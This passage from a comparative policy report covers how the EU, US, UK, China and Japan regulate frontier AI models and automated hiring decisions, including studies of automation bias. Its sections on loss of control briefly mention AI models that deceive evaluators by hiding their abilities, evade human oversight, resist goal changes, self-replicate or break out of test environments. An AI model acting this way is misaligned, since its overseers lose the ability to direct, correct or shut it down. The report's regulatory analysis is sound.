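- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming
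- assess and mitigate systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Article 55 requires the developer, as an organisation, to control the model, and does not mention an individual overseer or a stop button. The Commission supervises the developer. In this respect the EU's arrangement is closer to China's rules for public chatbots than to Article 14, though the EU and China look for very different harms.

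### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The details of Article 55, which is short, are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Outside experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the Singapore Consensus. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

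CSET notes that providers must always assess four "specified" risks, whatever else they find. The Code defines them as follows:

| Risk | What the provider must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
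| Cyber offence | Whether it could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The entry on loss of control lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that builds or improves other AI by itself. China's Framework 3.0 describes much the same behaviour. The EU text came out 14 months earlier and, unlike the framework, supports a binding duty.

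The Code also connects loss of control with human oversight. Its sources of systemic risk include a model's ability "to evade human oversight" and the level of oversight under which the model works. A European regulator can thus use "human oversight" to describe both a clerk rejecting a fraud score and an engineer supervising a model that can evade her oversight.

A signatory first writes a framework that divides each specified risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, and the company estimates when a model will reach the next tier. It then works out scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators by hiding its abilities, a problem TC260 later reported. Independent evaluators must also take part, except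 in some cases, such as when the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may proceed with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision.

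This is stricter than the Hiroshima code, which has no such stopping point. But the EU's Code lets each signatory choose its own tiers and decide what counts as acceptable. China's chatbot standard sets exact pass marks, though for other risks.

The Code also covers some work inside laboratories. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points during development, and their reports must describe any use of the model to develop or oversee other models. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that kept a very capable model in-house to design its successor might therefore argue that the duties did not yet apply to that model. China's measures on generative AI leave a similar gap.

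### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaking them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, block their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

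The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over many finished products, including chatbots that companies build on their own models and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. They can also fine the company and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. National authorities still handle most other cases, including AI in critical infrastructure and systems that police forces provide. These powers do not make Article 14 enforceable before it starts to apply.

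For the largest models, the outcome of a case would depend on Article 55, because the Code is not a law. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one gets no formal presumption that it has obeyed the Act. If a company released a model when its own framework required it to stop, the Commission would have strong evidence that it had failed to mitigate the risk. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that set lax risk tiers and respected them. The Commission's best argument would be that the framework fell short of the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

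## What do the United States and Britain require?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national statute comparable to the EU's AI Act for frontier models. Two US presidents have relied mostly on voluntary agreements with companies, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest developers. Britain tests models at a public institute. In both countries, much therefore depends on companies' own safety policies.

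### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that they would test their AI products for major risks, such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

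Biden made some reporting compulsory that October with Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it can oblige companies to act only where an existing statute allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industries vital to national security. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. They also had to hand over the results of their red-teaming, but they did not need permission to release the model.

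Biden's 2023 order defined the models of concern as those that might make weapons of mass destruction much easier for non-experts to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Loss of control was therefore one reason that American federal policy let officials see test results.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July and mainly gave tasks to government agencies. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan's central aim was to win the AI race, as an economic and national security imperative. To address catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate frontier models for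 dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the plan recommended research into controlling AI systems. Developers were not required to act on any of this.

A separate memorandum, M-25-21, addresses human oversight of ordinary decisions. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI. If an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, the agency must provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. A federal benefits office therefore has duties somewhat like those of the welfare office in the EU example, but the memorandum does not apply to a private bank.

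### A review that companies can decline

Trump returned to frontier models in June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review, which works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
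3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It covers only cyber abilities, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and models that evade control. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

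By September, the government had still not published the framework for this review. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than two dozen other organisations asked Trump to release it. They argued that the review allowed the government to deny or restrict public access to a model, and that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

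The order gives no such legal power. But a company with defence contracts might still hesitate to release a model against the NSA's advice. Outsiders can't judge how much pressure the process creates while its terms are secret.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but is not among the signatories whom Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, each company agreed to four layers of control:

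- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external reviewers

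The companies named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. They did not use the term "loss of control", but the promise about hacking covers part of that risk, including models that break out of a test environment, as in the incidents TC260 described.

Oversight under the accord applies to a company's controls. An auditor might find that a developer's monitoring missed a dangerous action, but the accord does not require anyone to appoint a person who can stop a particular system while it is running. It also does not help someone whose loan application a model has rejected.

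Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that there is no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law "over time" might make sense. Earlier that day, however, Trump had promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an earlier version of the Business Standard story.

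The promises have since become more specific. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders can now check whether a company has missed a deadline, but Reuters mentions no penalty for missing one.

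In October, Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At their first official meeting, they commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws.

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits, and the task force's name follows that order. The order gives developers no new safety duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) cites a poll in which 9% of respondents favoured the new term.

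| Federal document | Human oversight | Catastrophic risk | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Something a model might evade | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Compulsory reports |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Research into controlling AI | Government tests for cyber and weapons risks | No duties |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Absent | Cyber abilities only | Voluntary review |
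| White House accord (September 2026) | Auditors and board committees check company controls | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to systems | Voluntary promises |

### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

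Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
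- evades the control of its developer or user

California lawmakers wrote human oversight into the definition of catastrophic risk. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a theft doesn't meet the second condition, but an agent that steals the money by itself might, if the damage is large enough. The law does not require the company to put a person in the loop to prevent such a theft.

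A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state within set deadlines, and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. Chinese and European rules may not cover such models.

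Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in turnover and more for a larger one. SB 53 also gives no official the power to stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles SB 53, with similar thresholds and a duty to publish a safety framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature and the governor removed the ban in their final agreement.

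Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits address a weakness of California's SB 53, under which the state learns about a company's safety work mostly from the company. Their usefulness will depend partly on what the auditor may inspect. California has begun to address the quality of auditors, the subject of its SB 813, and Crowell & Moring report that new state laws create a process for validating them. This process can exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire one who is qualified.

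These laws address very large harms and protect individuals from automated decisions only incidentally. States deal with such decisions in separate laws, such as California's ban on firing a worker based solely on an AI system's output.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to prevent or override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress.

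The White House has also opposed individual bills. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

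None of this repeals existing state laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration partly concedes this, since it has to ask courts to strike down those laws or Congress to replace them.

A Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws.

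After Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, began rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). TC260 also warns about recursive self-improvement, but only in guidance.

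The bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56. Trump could then veto it, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this would be hard to achieve but sees signs of very broad support for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and "kill switches". A kill switch requirement would bring US federal law closer to the stop button in Article 14, depending on who had to be able to use it. There was still no comprehensive federal law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

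### Rules that companies write for themselves

The leading developers had safety frameworks before any American state required them. Under such a framework, a company tests what a model can do and commits to stronger safeguards if the model reaches a certain level of capability.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached it needed stronger protection against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and tighter security against theft. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these measures to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

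OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracked biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needed sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development, because it could be dangerous before any customer used it.

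These frameworks are more specific about capabilities and safeguards than SB 53, and they can affect real decisions. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. No federal law on frontier models required OpenAI to do so.

But a company can also change its framework when compliance would put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the third version of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

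These exceptions have some logic, because a company that paused alone might lose the market to a less careful competitor. But they also make the commitment weakest under intense competition, when the public would most need it.

State law now gives the frameworks some legal force. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own published framework. A developer that weakens its framework first only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, provided that the framework still covers the topics the law requires. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly but, like the EU's Code of Practice, lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

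### Britain tests without a statute

Britain's approach dates from a 2023 white paper, in which the government chose five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest harmful decisions. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Ministers did not put the principles into law.

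In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill either. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can put pressure on ministers but cannot make law.

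Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release. Britain therefore has public expertise on catastrophic risk but no binding rule of its own on it for frontier developers. A company that sells the same model in France still has to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

British law is much firmer on decisions about individuals. Under data protection law, as revised by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell that person about it. They can then make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For example, if a bank lets an algorithm alone refuse a loan, the applicant can insist that a person get involved. EU data protection law gives people a similar right.

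### How much of "Western AI safety" is law?

Only part of what people call Western AI safety is public law. On catastrophic risk, the main binding rules for frontier developers are the EU's Article 55 and the American state laws, though the New York law and the Illinois audit requirement are not yet in effect. The federal accord and British testing depend on companies' consent. Even where a law is binding, the company usually writes the detailed rules on which capabilities are dangerous and when to stop.

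Much of the rest is advocacy. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither the federal government nor any of the three states has given an official that general power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for leading companies to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of the government's position. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI.

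Britain has a general right to human intervention in individual decisions. The United States has rules for federal agencies but no general federal equivalent that covers private companies, so Americans' protection depends on their state and the type of decision.

The US federal government is closer to Japan than to the European Union on consequences, the fifth question of the test. Both governments set out what developers should do about extreme risks, but compliance is voluntary. California is closer to the EU, though its fines are smaller.

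## Would a hiring system need the same human checks everywhere?

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for office jobs. An AI agent ranks the applicants, passes the top 100 to a recruiter and emails rejections to the other 900, whose applications nobody reads. The company's duties to those 900 people depend on whether it is hiring in Tokyo, Beijing, Berlin or Los Angeles. Most of these duties come from data protection law, not from laws or guidance written for AI. The EU, China and California each have a rule on decisions that a machine makes alone, but Japan does not.

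### Berlin and Beijing

Berlin has the strictest rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The 900 rejections are therefore unlawful unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a specific law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented.

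Consent is a weak basis because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. The company has a better chance of relying on necessity. In guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need a machine to draw up a shortlist. That argument is harder to make with 1,000 applications, which two recruiters could read in about a week. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the necessity exception even where a person could have made the decision.

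If the company does qualify, applicants can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under Article 13, the company must also tell them that it uses automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

The company can't avoid all this by having a recruiter click "approve" 900 times. Under the same guidelines, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. If a recruiter always follows the agent's ranking, the company may be in the same legal position as if it had no recruiter.

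These rules apply today. The AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so from December 2027 Article 26 will also require the company to have a trained overseer.

In Beijing, the main clause is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. It requires the company to make its automated decisions transparent and their results fair. If a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law does not define "major influence", but losing a job opportunity would probably qualify.

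The EU forbids the automatic rejection unless an exception applies, whereas China allows it until the applicant objects. This makes the Chinese right easy to miss. Article 17 requires the company to tell applicants the purpose and method of its data processing, but the law does not require it as explicitly as the GDPR does to disclose that the decision is automated. A rejected applicant may therefore never learn that she could refuse the automated decision. If she does refuse, a person has to take part in the new decision, but the law does not specify what training or authority that person must have.

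Article 24 still gives her more protection than the generative AI measures or the May 2026 agent policy. The measures exempt internal tools, and the "user" in the agent policy is probably the employer in this case.

### Tokyo

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) has no counterpart to Article 22 or Article 24. The company must specify what it will use applicants' data for and tell them. Applicants can ask to see their data and have factual errors corrected. They have no right to a human decision, so the 900 rejections are lawful if the company handled the data properly.

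In a 2019 case, Recruit Career, which ran a large job site for students, used their browsing histories to predict how likely they were to turn down a job offer, and sold the scores to employers. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data regulator, issued formal recommendations against the company for passing on personal data without proper consent. If the students had agreed to the transfer, the lack of a human check on the scores would not have broken Japan's data protection law.

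The Guidelines are more relevant, because their non-binding advice on evaluating individuals would apply to all 900 applicants. In the outline of the appendix, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry list an "AI recruitment assistant" for interviews and evaluations among the benefits of newer kinds of AI. They also list risks, including discriminatory outputs and decisions that nobody can explain, both of which could occur here. The outline contains no specific advice on automatic rejection.

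Japan may also have had less reason to legislate. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 40% of Japanese managers reported having at least one automated management tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 90% in the United States. The survey was about managing workers, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring.

### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the company can send the 900 rejections today without involving a person, as long as the agent does not discriminate unlawfully. State regulations in force since October 2025 explain how existing employment law applies to automated tools, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *California Civil Rights Council's Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision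 Systems enter into force* notes that employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years. A rejected applicant who suspects bias can then ask a court or agency to examine the agent's output years later.

The state's privacy regulator has issued a second set of rules. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They apply to companies covered by California's consumer privacy act, mainly larger ones and those that handle a lot of personal data.

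California's rules apply only to technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to use and interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This is the clearest definition of a real human check in any of the four cities. An earlier draft would also have covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, but the agency narrowed it to simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions.

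The company in the example has no reviewer, so from January it must notify applicants before it uses the agent and, on request, explain the agent's logic and the outcome. In principle, applicants can opt out of the automated decision, unless the company lets them appeal to a qualified person who can reverse it.

Hiring has a separate exception, however. According to National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025), an employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to do the job and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. An agent that also scans for false identities might not meet that condition. If the exception applies, the 900 applicants will know that a machine is judging them but will have no way to get a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency also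 dropped a proposed duty to notify people after an adverse decision.

California protects employees more than job applicants. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must then receive a written notice that names a person to contact.

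If the company hires one of its top 100 applicants and a productivity tool later recommends firing her, a manager would have to check the recommendation, for example against her personnel file or her work. But the law also lets the manager check it against the same data the tool used. That check would expose an error in the calculation, but not a faulty time clock that recorded her as absent.

The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over it. An employer might claim that the score was only one factor. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules, which helps the employee. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than the cost of a careful review. A draft reproduced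 in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but under the final text they depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor.

The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 covered hiring. It would have applied to virtually all employment decisions and also protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools and to overly broad restrictions. In a statement from his office about the new version, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Xi Jinping has used almost the same words about AI in general, while McNerney's refer to a manager who checks a dismissal.

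### The four cities compared

Table entries that begin with a date describe duties that do not apply yet. "Advice" means that the duty appears only in Japan's Guidelines.

| The company must | Tokyo | Beijing | Berlin | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants | The purpose of using their data (APPI, Arts. 17 and 21). Advice: that AI evaluates them | Purpose and method of processing (PIPL, Art. 17), and an explanation on request (Art. 24) | That a machine decides, and the logic involved (GDPR, Art. 13) | From January 2027: a notice before use (privacy rules, § 7220) and an explanation on request (§ 7222) |
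| Assign an overseer | Advice: a human should make a reasonable judgement | Only if the applicant refuses a purely automated decision (PIPL, Art. 24) | A person must take a real part unless an exception applies (GDPR, Art. 22). From December 2027: a trained overseer (AI Act, Art. 26) | No duty. From January 2027: involving a qualified reviewer takes the company outside the rules on automated decisions (§ 7001) |
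| Allow an appeal | No, only correction of wrong data (APPI, Art. 34) | A channel for requests, and a lawsuit if the company refuses one (PIPL, Art. 50) | Yes, to a person, where an exception allows the automated decision (GDPR, Art. 22(3)) | From January 2027: an opt-out or a human appeal, unless the hiring exception applies (§ 7221) |
| Keep records | Advice: keep logs within reason | Impact assessment and processing records for three years (PIPL, Arts. 55 and 56) | Record of processing (GDPR, Art. 30) and impact assessment (Art. 35). From December 2027: logs for six months (AI Act, Art. 26) | Employment and decision data for four years (civil rights rules, § 11013) |
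| Pay for a breach | Up to ¥100 million, but only for defying the regulator's order (APPI, Arts. 178 and 184) | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases (PIPL, Art. 66) | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (GDPR, Art. 83) | From January 2027: up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments (Civil Code, § 1798.155) |

In this example, Beijing's rules are closer to Berlin's than Los Angeles's are. An applicant in Beijing can insist that the decision not be purely automated, but one in Los Angeles probably can't, even in 2027. If each missing notice counted as a violation, California's fines would total $2.5 million for 1,000 applicants.

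If the company wanted one procedure for all four cities, it could adopt the German one, in which a competent person decides each case. That would satisfy Article 24 in China, follow the advice in Japan and meet California's definition of human involvement. The company would still need to adjust its notices and record keeping.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All of these rules rely on a human reviewer noticing when the agent's work is wrong. Reviewers may not notice because of automation bias, the over-reliance that the Japanese ministries and EU legislators both warn about. A recruiter who sees "rank 812 of 1,000" before she opens a file is likely to read it as a weak candidate's.

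*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI, which for some participants was a system that discriminated and for others a system designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

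In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured how far a biased system can shift people's choices. They gave 528 people résumés of similar quality for 16 occupations, with names and memberships that suggested the candidates' race. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers, and professional recruiters might resist more, although the European study gives little reason to expect it.

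Experience does help in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
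| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still got over half of those cases wrong. Doctors can also learn to see the correct answer in a mammogram, whereas nobody can find out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so recruiters get much less practice at recognising the agent's errors.

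### Twenty seconds per file

Now suppose the company adds a reviewer, who gets 20 seconds for each of the 900 rejections. That makes five hours of work. Assume that 10% of the rejections are wrong, which means that 90 suitable people are about to lose their chance. Assume also that in 20 seconds she notices the problem in one wrong rejection out of four, and that she overrules the agent in half of the cases she notices:

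90 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 11

She rescues 11 applicants and approves the other 79 rejections. The two fractions are invented but not wildly pessimistic. If she did as well as the inexperienced radiologists, who did not have to work at this speed, she would rescue 18.

With five minutes per file, she might notice three problems out of four and overrule the agent in four of five such cases. She would then rescue 54 people, but the work would take 75 hours, nearly two weeks of full-time reading. Much of the agent's value to the company lies in avoiding those hours. (The calculation leaves out the opposite mistake, in which she overrules a correct rejection.)

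She could instead spend the five hours reading 60 randomly chosen rejected files for five minutes each. She would save only about four people from wrongful rejection, but four errors in 60 files would suggest dozens more among the other 840. The company would then have grounds to stop the agent and fix it before sending anything.

### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who quote his criticism, also mention the "moral crumple zone",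 the position of a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had real control over it. The reviewer with 20 seconds per file is in that position, and if one of the 79 complains, the company can point out that a human looked at the file.

Green wrote about public agencies, but his argument applies especially to the rules on hiring, because in Berlin, Beijing and Los Angeles the main restrictions cover only decisions that a machine makes alone. A human reviewer adds a safeguard, but if her involvement counts, it also frees the company from its duties under those clauses, including the applicant's right to refuse in China and the notice in California. A company could hire her to avoid those duties and have little interest in how many errors she finds.

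The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have rigorous training, regular reviews and enough authority to question an output. The mammography results support the point about expertise. The design of the task matters too. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) found that participants relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the interface made them think first, for instance by having them decide before seeing the suggestion. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that asks its recruiters which interface they prefer may choose a less effective one.

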